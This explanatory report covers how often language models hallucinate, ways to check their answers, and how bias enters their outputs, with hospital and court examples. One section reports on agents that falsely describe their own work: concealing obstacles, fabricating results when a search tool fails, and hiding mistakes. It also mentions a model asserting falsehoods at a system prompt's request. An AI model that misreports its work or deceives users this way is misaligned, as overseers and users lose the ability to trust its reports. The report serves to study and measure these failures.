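The newer Astra is therefore worse than the one it replaced, although it answers many questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer correctly than either, but when it lacks the right answer it is about a fifth as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to give a wrong one. Fable 5.2's first place for accuracy likewise doesn't show how often it gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

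Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives a much lower figure for Carbon on the same version of the test. It matches OpenAI's 4.2% only by coincidence. Voss's figure is probably a share of all questions. Both figures for Carbon would then be correct if it answered about 62% correctly, because 11% of the remaining 38% is 4.2%. On the same assumption, GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to at most 23% of all questions, which is still several times Carbon's share but sounds much less alarming than 59%.

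Most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025 gave no credit for abstaining. AA-Omniscience, one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main index, is a sign of change. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's higher score partly to fewer hallucinations. A month later, the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon first on both AA-Omniscience and the overall index.

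### When a model abstains less

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safety filters. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower.

If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, Mythos 5.1's additional answers must have been wrong slightly more often than right. For example, out of ten questions that Mythos 5 would have declined, Mythos 5.1 might get four right and six wrong, which would raise its accuracy but lower its net score. This would help in a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, but a nurse looking up doses would get six wrong doses where Mythos 5 would have declined to answer. Mythos 5.1 declined only 2% of the questions on AA-Omniscience.

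A model may also sound confident when it is unsure. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the developer's own report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic says the model sometimes did this. Anthropic describes a related fault in Mythos 5.1, which complied more often than other recent Claude models when a system prompt asked it to assert something it knew to be false and the harm seemed low. Companies that build products on the model write the system prompt, which users normally can't see.

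### Summaries of supplied text

Closed-book hallucination rates are a poor guide to the accuracy of summaries, because a model doesn't need memorised facts to summarise a text. The best evidence from medicine concerns older models. In the San Francisco study by Williams and colleagues, 42 of 100 summaries by GPT-4 contained a hallucination. In a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), clinicians checked 450 notes that a model had written from consultation transcripts and found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences.

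These results are closer than they look. The 1.47% is 191 hallucinated sentences out of 12,999 in 450 notes, or about 42 for every 100 notes. Some notes probably had more than one, so the share of notes affected would be below 42%. A vendor could accurately describe such a product as 98.5% free of hallucination even if a doctor found a hallucination in every third or fourth note.

Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the hallucinations serious, or 84 sentences. The notes also left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. Only 286 of those omissions (17%) were serious, but that is still more than three times the number of serious hallucinations.

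### Long answers

A long answer contains many claims, so the error rate depends on whether the tester counts claims or whole answers. Aigazine reports both rates for three older OpenAI models, which the company tested on thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. Another model with web access checked the facts.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
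| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the first rate fell by almost half and the second by a third. The second rate is more relevant to someone who acts on a whole answer, such as a patient reading about a new prescription.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on difficult material, ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning.

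OpenAI warns against reading these results as the rate in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that were prone to hallucination. This makes the absolute error rate too high, and may also make the new model look better than it is in comparisons. If two models each get 5% of questions wrong, but not the same 5%, the second will look far better on a set made up of the first model's mistakes, although neither is more accurate overall. The sample also leaves out errors that users failed to notice, which may be the most dangerous ones in medicine or law.

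### Agents that report work they did not do

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Its final report can contain hallucinations that readers can't catch by checking an encyclopedia, such as a claim that it ran a test when it did not.

OpenAI uses two tests to measure how often models misreport their own work. Its coding-deception test counts false statements in the model's final message about what it finished, what it checked, which tools it could access or whether jobs were still running in the background. In its broken-search-tool test, the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge this in its final message. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such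 behaviour in its products, so the rates should be higher than in normal use.

GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in every one of these tests, but by very different amounts.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate as a multiple of GPT-6 Astra's |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers when the model lacked the right one (AA-Omniscience) | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark | 2.9 |
| False reports on coding tasks | 4 |
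| Failure to admit that search was unavailable | 10 |

GPT-6.2 Astra lost some of this progress. 极客公园 reports from OpenAI's system card that the model concealed obstacles, such as a missing file, in 22.28% of tests, up from 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra. Its fabrication rate when the search tool was broken rose from 7.58% to 23.00%. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's overview, which acknowledges that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely to omit known obstacles from their reports. The company found them similar to GPT-6 Astra on most other tests of whether they behaved as intended.

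Models also make false reports outside tests designed to provoke them. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six cases in September 2026 of models hiding mistakes and making up data. These cases show that the problem exists, but we can't calculate its rate without knowing how many tasks the models performed.

### Health questions

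Developers often cite HealthBench, a set of tests from OpenAI, as evidence of how well a model handles medical questions. A grading model scores each answer against a list of criteria. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians' work, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. An answer can lose points for leaving out a useful warning even if every sentence in it is true, so Astra's score doesn't mean that 35% of its answers were false.

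Long answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The choice of questions affects the score far more. Astra scored 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard.

OpenAI also tested competitors' models on HealthBench Professional. Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9, Fable 5.1 scored 58.1, Claude Opus 5 scored 56.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52.1. OpenAI wrote the test, ran it and graded it with one of its own models, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than an outside tester's would be. It also had to correct the score of 63.4 it first published for its own model, Astra, after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

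A newer model isn't necessarily better. On a mental-health benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 53.3%, down from 58.7% for its predecessor. 极客公园 attributes the drop to the model rushing to answer instead of asking for more context.

### What these figures mean for a particular task

A published hallucination rate can help a user choose between models if the test resembles the user's task. Someone who wants drug facts from a model's memory should look at closed-book results, and someone who wants discharge summaries should look for a study of summaries. The broken-search-tool test is more relevant to a lawyer who asks an agent to find precedents.

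The number of errors a user will meet is much harder to predict. Suppose a pharmacist asks 100 questions about common drugs and the model gets 95 right. If it answers 59% of the other 5 wrongly, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with the questions it didn't get right on AA-Omniscience, there will be about 3 wrong answers. At Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11%, there will probably be one or none. If the questions are about rare diseases and the model gets only 40 right, the same rates produce about 35 and 7 wrong answers. The pharmacist doesn't know in advance how many questions the model will get right, and the hallucination rate may be different for medicine than for the test's 42 subjects combined.

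Voss cites a public tracker that had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, lawyers had cited 15 cases that did not exist, and the sanctions exceeded $110,000. The rise could reflect more hallucination, more lawyers using AI or more judges checking citations. The count also can't show how often models hallucinate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right.

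A measured hallucination rate applies only to the model version and settings tested, even if the test closely matches the user's task. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra after eleven weeks, and in that time the failure rate with a broken search tool tripled. A hospital that depends on such a model therefore needs to estimate the rate on its own cases, and to do so again whenever the model changes.

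## How to check an answer for hallucination

A hospital has to find hallucinations in individual answers before it can measure how often a model hallucinates on the hospital's cases. The checks differ mainly in how much they depend on the model that wrote the answer. Checking the answer with a calculator or against a published guideline doesn't depend on the model at all. Asking the model again or measuring activity inside its network shows only how confident the model is, and models are sometimes confident when they are wrong.

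### Proofs, calculations and code

Mechanical checks are the strongest, but they work only for some kinds of output. If a model calculates a dose, a nurse can check the arithmetic on a calculator. If it writes a program, a developer can run the program on inputs with known correct results. These tests take little effort, but the program may still fail on an input nobody tried. A formal proof can rule out a particular fault for every input.

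Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). That is far more than anyone could read, but nobody has to, because the kernel of Rocq, a proof-checking program, checked them step by step. If Claude had invented a step, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

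The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program masses of generated input to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned the expected outcome of these tests into a property to prove, namely that the program finishes normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The work took a few weeks, whereas proofs of this kind used to take experts years. The guarantee holds for a simplified model of a RISC-V computer running Linux, and it doesn't rule out other bugs.

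A proof checker can't check whether the stated property is the right one. For example, a library that reads dates could turn 3 July into 7 March every time without crashing, and a proof that it never crashes would still be valid.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often proofs leave out what the program is supposed to do. The team used Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks each program against conditions written into its code. Following another team's method, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on the result, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification of the task. A condition can also state the requirement directly, so a proof without that reference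 is not necessarily empty. The example in the prompt also had no condition on its result, so the model was following that pattern.

A condition can refer to the specification and still be too weak. In one example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of zero or more. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0 and the verifier accepts it. They also built a system in which every accepted program had a condition tied to its specification, but 11.5% of the accepted programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests.

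Published specifications can be wrong too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code, and found that 80 of its 161 entries had arguably wrong reference specifications.

Someone has to read the statement that the model proved, but it is usually much shorter than the proof. This is easiest when experts have already agreed on the wording. After Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for checked proofs, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that their theorem matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Nobody has written a formal statement of what it means for a patient summary to be faithful to the notes, so most medical and legal answers need a different check.

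### Whether the source exists and supports the claim

The best way to check a factual claim is usually to compare it with a source that the model didn't write. Someone first has to confirm that the source exists, which often takes less than a minute with a database search. They then have to find the relevant passage and understand it well enough to tell whether it supports the claim, which can take much longer for a court judgment or a clinical trial.

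Courts provide the best public record of what happens when people skip these checks. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, put it at 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Voss's figure of 1,598 US cases by June 2026 is higher than the US count for October, so it may have been a worldwide total.

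Vaquill found that 885 of the US entries concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Many entries record only a warning, and 116 of the 587 involving lawyers mention a professional sanction.

The penalties depended partly on how the lawyers responded once someone noticed the errors. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a US federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), another appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said the sanctions might have been lighter if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing.

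Language models can invent evidence as well as case law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing that contained police testimony made up by ChatGPT. The lawyer needed to compare the filing with the trial record, because a search for precedents would not have caught the invented testimony.

Charlotin labels material in the database as "Fabricated" or "Misrepresented", and some filings contain both. Morris James (2025), a Delaware law firm, describes one such filing in *An v. Archblock*, decided in April 2025. The filing cited some cases that didn't exist and some real cases that didn't support the points made. The man who filed it had no lawyer and told the court, wrongly, that he had confirmed all the citations. Checking only whether each case existed would have missed the misrepresented ones.

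A correction can leave false claims in place, as happened in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a brief that their lawyer had revised with an AI tool. Five days later the defendants reported "fictitious citations, fabricated quotations, and hallucinated legal propositions", in the words of the Delaware Court of Chancery's letter in the case. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day, which removed the quotation marks around the invented passages but still described the cases wrongly (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*).

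The lawyer insisted that the cases themselves were real. Brinsa accepts this, but it is hard to reconcile with the court's mention of fictitious citations in its letter. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior colleague and a paralegal. The court fined him $2,500 for failing to verify the brief, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

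Some courts now require lawyers to check their sources. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new rule that requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who read "accurately cited" narrowly might check only the name, date and page number, and miss a false description like the ones in *Leiske*.

The defendants in *Leiske* found the errors within days because they had a strong reason to read the cases. Nobody has the same incentive to look for mistakes in a discharge summary, so a hospital has to assign someone to check it.

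Even a careful comparison with a source has limits. The source may be out of date, or a higher court may have overturned a cited judgment. A patient's record may contain an error from an earlier summary.

### Asking the same question several times

Without a source to check against, a user can ask the model the same question several times. Made-up answers often vary. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Comparing only the wording doesn't work, because "seven days" and "a week" mean the same thing. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal published a method in *Nature* that compares meanings instead, using a measure they called semantic entropy.

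The program first samples several answers, at a temperature high enough for them to vary. It then uses a language model to compare the answers, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Seven days" implies "at least five days", but the reverse isn't true, so these two go in different groups. Finally, the program calculates how widely the answers are spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

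Here p is the share of answers in a group, and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. This simplest version needs only the text of the answers. Another version uses the probabilities the model assigned to the answers.

Suppose a doctor asks ten times how long a patient should take an antibiotic.

| Meaning | Examples of wording | Answers | p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | "5 days", "a five-day course" | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
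| Seven days | "7 days", "one week" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| Ten days | "10 days" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The total is about 1.30 bits. It would have been 0 if all ten answers had meant five days, and log₂ 10, or 3.32, if no two had meant the same thing. A program that compared only the wording could also give 3.32 for ten differently phrased answers that all meant five days.

A result of 1.30 means the doctor should look the answer up. It doesn't show which answer is right, and the largest group of answers may be wrong. There is no natural cut-off between safe and unsafe scores, so a hospital would have to choose one by testing the method on questions whose answers it already knows.

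Now suppose the hospital's guideline specifies seven days but all ten answers give five. There is only one group, so p is 1 and H is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Asking a hundred times wouldn't help if the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which vary from one sample to the next, not consistent ones.

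A model can repeat the same wrong answer for several reasons. The training text may repeat a mistake, or a familiar association may outweigh the prompt, as when models answered "Einstein" because of his link with relativity. The prompt may also contain the error. At a temperature of 0, the answers will be nearly identical even if the model gives other answers almost the same probability.

The method also multiplies the computation needed. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and the program may have to test each pair in both directions, although comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group takes fewer tests. A summary with 50 statements would need a separate question about each statement and ten answers to each question, or 500 answers in all. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that when a problem needs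 several steps of reasoning, there may be many valid routes to the right answer. Differences between samples therefore don't necessarily mean that any of them is wrong.

### Signals from inside the model

Liu and colleagues instead look for signs of uncertainty while the model is writing a single answer. The simplest sign is perplexity, which here is higher when the model gave its own words lower probabilities. If the model gave the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36, and the perplexity is 1 divided by the cube root of 0.36, or about 1.41. It would be 1 if every token had a probability of 1. Perplexity is a crude signal because it also rises when the model spreads probability over many ways of phrasing the same fact.

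Liu and colleagues' own approach uses the network's final step. To produce each token, the network first reduces the text so far to a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. The final step turns this point into a score for every token. Liu and colleagues estimate how far the point would have to move before a rival token overtook the one with the highest score. A short distance means that another token nearly had the highest score. They average this distance over many rival tokens and then over the whole answer. A related measure compares the direction of the point with the direction the network associates with the top token.

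The study tested these measures on 1,319 multiple-choice questions about common sense, using a small Llama model from Meta, and counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks less certain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.2% |
| Match with the top token's direction | 66.1% |
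| Distance to rival tokens | 69.2% |

Even the best of these signals puts about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. That might be good enough to decide which answers a pharmacist should check first, but not which ones can go unchecked. The signals need only one answer and no extra training. But because they measure uncertainty, they miss errors that the model makes with confidence, as semantic entropy does. They also require access to the network, so they can't be used with most commercial assistants.

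Another option is to train a probe, a small program that learns from labelled examples which patterns of activity inside the model accompany wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar program to predict whether a question was answerable. Liu and colleagues warn that trained detectors can be sensitive to distribution shift, a difference between the material they learned from and the material they judge. For example, a probe trained on trivia questions might do badly on radiology reports.

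### Detectors on unfamiliar material

Detectors can also work from the text alone. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, introduced HALUCHECK, a large test of this ability in English and Chinese. They took true passages from Wikipedia and question-and-answer collections and had language models plant errors in them, such as a wrong date or an invented detail. They did the same with records of agents at work, for instance making the agent misread a search result or act on a plan with no basis. Fourteen language models then judged whether each item contained an error. A correct verdict earned 1 point and "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always answered "uncertain" would score 50%.

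| Model | English text | English agent records | Chinese text | Chinese agent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 72.3% | 84.4% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 72.4% | 63.1% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 65.8% | 68.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 52.8% | 52.9% | 49.9% |

Newer models have since replaced the best of these, so current scores are probably higher. The gap between scores on text and on agent records may be harder to close. A model can often spot a wrong date because the right one was in its training data, but general knowledge can't reveal that an agent misread a file. To detect that, the model has to compare each step in a long record with the ones before it. Models were also worse at locating errors than at noticing them, and a reader who is told only that a ten-page record contains an error still has to find it.

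Qiu and colleagues then trained two small Qwen models on 5,000 pairs of true and altered examples from HALUCHECK. Both models became better at finding errors in other HALUCHECK examples. On other researchers' tests, they improved on Chinese text but became worse on English text and agent records. Qiu and colleagues suspect that these tests contained different kinds of errors and more complicated contexts. A supplier's accuracy figure may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector works on a hospital's own notes, so the hospital should test the detector on notes in which staff have already marked the errors.

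The planted errors may differ from the ones that models make naturally. But across the fourteen models, HALUCHECK scores correlated strongly with the ability to find natural hallucinations.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Qiu and colleagues found that five Qwen models detected hallucinations better when given web search results. Searching usually helped more than step-by-step reasoning alone. The weaker models gained most, but some still did worse with search results than the best models did without them. Retrieval can also help when a model writes an answer, by supplying facts that the model never learned or that changed after its training. The reader can then check the retrieved document, such as the guideline that gives a drug's dose.

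Many legal research tools use retrieval and still hallucinate. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research tool sold to lawyers. The appeals court said the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal ...". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, a 2026 blog post by guestposter, quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England cited a case that didn't exist. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

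Retrieval can fail at several points. The search may miss the right document or return an old version of it. The model may misreport a document that is in the prompt, as GPT-4 did when it summarised emergency notes. If the document doesn't contain the answer, the model may fill the gap from memory, and the reader may assume that this part came from the document too. The document itself may also be wrong, and a faithful answer will repeat its error.

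A link beside a sentence shows that the system fetched a page. Retrieval makes it quicker to check that the page supports the sentence, but the reader still has to check.

### One dosing answer, claim by claim

In the invented hospital, a doctor asks the model how much of an antibiotic to give the man with pneumonia. The antibiotic, drug A, and its doses are fictional. The system has fetched his record and the hospital's guideline. The model answers that he weighs 82 kg and is allergic to penicillin, so he should have drug A. It adds that section 4.2 of the guideline recommends 5 mg per kg once a day, that his dose is therefore 410 mg, and that his kidney function requires no change to the dose.

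The doctor splits the answer into claims and checks each against the most direct source.

| Claim | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He weighs 82 kg | Today's nursing chart | False: he weighs 62 kg |
| He is allergic to penicillin | Admitting doctor's note | False: he has no known allergies |
| The guideline covers drug A in section 4.2 | The guideline's contents page | True |
| It recommends 5 mg per kg once a day | The text of section 4.2 | Incomplete: the dose is 3 mg per kg if kidney function is reduced |
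| 5 × 82 = 410 | A calculator | True |
| His kidney function requires no change | Today's blood test and section 4.2 | False: his kidney function is reduced |

A calculator check shows that the arithmetic is correct, but with the right weight and the reduced dose the result would be 3 × 62 = 186 mg. The model's dose is more than twice that. Checking that section 4.2 exists wouldn't have caught the problem either, because the model left out the exception for patients with reduced kidney function.

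To check the allergy, the doctor has to go back to the admitting doctor's note. The model's earlier summary is also in the record, but it lists the false allergy, so it would agree with the new answer. Since the man has no allergy, he can have the first-choice antibiotic and doesn't need drug A.

Asking the model ten times might have helped with one of these errors. If his kidney function required no dose change according to six answers and a lower dose according to four, the semantic entropy for that claim would be 0.97 bits, which is a reason to look it up. But the false allergy would be in the prompt every time, so all ten answers would probably repeat it, giving an entropy of 0.

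Section 4.2 also requires staff to measure the patient's blood level of drug A before the second dose. The model's answer didn't mention this, so the table has no row for it. The doctor will notice the omission only by reading the whole section and asking what a complete answer should have included.

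## How bias gets into a model's answers

Suppose a hospital has compared enough pairs of patients to be sure that its model suggests weaker painkillers for women. The bias could come from the training text, the filters that developers applied to it, the ratings used in post-training, the wording of the prompt or the way the program chooses each word. Fixing one often leaves the others unchanged.

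### What the training text covers

Models learn from available text, which covers some people much better than others. Helsedirektoratet points out that women have historically been under-represented in clinical studies, and that journals publish positive findings more often than negative ones. The medical literature used to train a model therefore contains more evidence about men than about women, and more about treatments that worked than about ones that failed. Local practice can also be missing, since Norwegian web addresses made up only 0.3% of a large web crawl in February 2025.

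In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of training text for African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. A classifier found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, excluding one collection of educational texts. Even these shares are probably too high, because speakers who checked a sample from one collection found no features of the variety in more than half of the texts. Of the texts that did have them, 51% seemed unlikely to come from a native speaker, and some were posts by companies imitating the style.

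Training text with good coverage would still contain associations between words. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, explain that people and models both learn from which words occur together. If "nurse" often appears near "she", a model will link the two even if no sentence in its training text claims that nurses are women.

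### Filters and ratings

Before training, developers run automated filters over web text to remove abuse and poor writing. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English, which leaves even less African American English in the training data.

In post-training, many developers use a reward model, a program that learns from human ratings to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, in mainstream English and in a machine translation into African American English. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in the translated version. One ranked a refusal above an answer that revealed the PIN when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but reversed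 that ranking when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The translations were only moderately natural, so odd wording may explain some of the drop.

The reward models also favoured replies in mainstream English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) found the same tendency in current assistants, which can recognise features of the dialect but overwhelmingly answer in mainstream English. This isn't necessarily harmful. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered this way.

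### The wording of the prompt

The way a user asks can make a bias larger or smaller. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version of the same meaning. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The standard versions got better ratings, and the gap generally widened when a model rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by 52%. Asking a model to choose between two applicants may therefore give a more biased result than asking it to rate each one separately.

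### How 60/40 becomes 100/0

Suppose 60% of the heart-failure patients in a model's training text are men and 40% are women, and the model has learned these proportions exactly. If a teacher asks it for 1,000 invented cases, then each time it reaches "The patient is a 68-year-old", it gives "man" a probability of 0.6 and "woman" 0.4. The number of men among the 1,000 cases depends on the sampling temperature.

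| Temperature | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 692 | 308 |
| 0.2 | 884 | 116 |
| 0 (always the most likely word) | 1,000 | 0 |

The model's parameters are the same in every row. The low temperatures that Helsedirektoratet recommends for consistent medical answers therefore also exaggerate whatever pattern the model has learned.

Rewarding a model for correct guesses can have the same effect. If the task were to guess the sex of a real patient from this population, always answering "man" would be right 60% of the time. Answering "man" at random in 60% of cases would be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But a model that used the better guessing strategy to write teaching cases would make every patient a man, even though 40% of the real patients are women.

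Language models can exaggerate how many patients with a condition are of one sex. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that 901 of 1,000 heart-failure cases written by GPT-4 described men, compared with about half of real patients. The later GPT-4o still over-represented men in 73% of the 15 conditions tested, but over-represented women in the rest. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, reports that 79.2% of one model's hypertension cases described men, compared with 42.4% in national data.

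Those studies can't separate the effect of word selection from that of skewed training text. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) comes closer, using diffusion language models, which fill in the blanks of a text in varying order instead of writing from left to right. It changed only the selection method. On prompts where one model assigned about equal probability to both sexes, 55% of the characters were male when the program filled in one token at a time, and 80% were male when it filled in four at once to save time. When the program settled the character's gender first, the male share stayed at 51–52%.

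How much models exaggerate also depends on the disease. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* found that o3-mini over-represented Black patients by a median of 44% across 18 conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 by a median of 31%. But *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* found no over-representation of Black or Hispanic patients in the cancer cases that three chatbots wrote.

### Justified and unjustified differences

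A lower dose of drug A is justified for patients with reduced kidney function because their kidneys clear the drug more slowly. Giving women a weaker painkiller is unjustified unless something else about their cases calls for it.

The line is hard to draw in medicine because doctors sometimes use a patient's group as a stand-in for something they haven't measured, and the stand-in can be wrong. For years, many laboratories estimated kidney function with an equation that multiplied the result by about 1.16 if the patient was Black. Suppose a hospital lowers the dose of a drug when the estimate is below 60, and two patients, one white and one Black, both have an unadjusted estimate of 55. The white patient gets the lower dose, but the Black patient's estimate is raised to 64, so he gets the full dose even though his kidneys may be no better.

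In 2021, US kidney specialists recommended dropping the race factor from the equation used to estimate kidney function. The newer equation still includes sex, because men have more muscle on average and muscle produces the substance that the blood test measures. A model's training text contains both equations and decades of papers that used the old one. *Same child, different risk* cites a study by Omiye and colleagues, who found that four commercial models repeated debunked medical claims about race. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* lists kidney function, lung capacity and skin thickness among the topics on which models have given race-based answers.

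Developers can also go too far in making a model treat groups alike. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward identical treatment of groups. A developer who trains for high scores on such tests may remove justified differences along with unjustified ones. In one of the paper's examples, Claude wrongly answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

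### Harms of representation and allocation

A harm of representation occurs when a model portrays a group in a false or demeaning way, or leaves it out, as in the teaching cases where 90% of heart-failure patients are men. A harm of allocation occurs when a group gets less of something, such as jobs, loans or, in the case of the weaker painkiller, pain relief. The first can lead to the second if students who learn from those teaching cases are slower to suspect heart failure in women.

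### Why a model can reject a stereotype and still act on it

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, found prejudice against speakers of African American English in models that expressed no hostility when asked about race. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard English and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. GPT-4 linked African American English most strongly with words such as "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". When the prompts named African Americans, its top words included "intelligent" and "brilliant".

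The hidden associations also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English speakers and 22.8% of the standard English speakers.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers recognise open racism and remove it through filtering and ratings, but have no comparable measures against subtler racism. Their comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, supports this. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words the models linked to African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For words linked to speakers of African American English, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change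 that could be due to chance.

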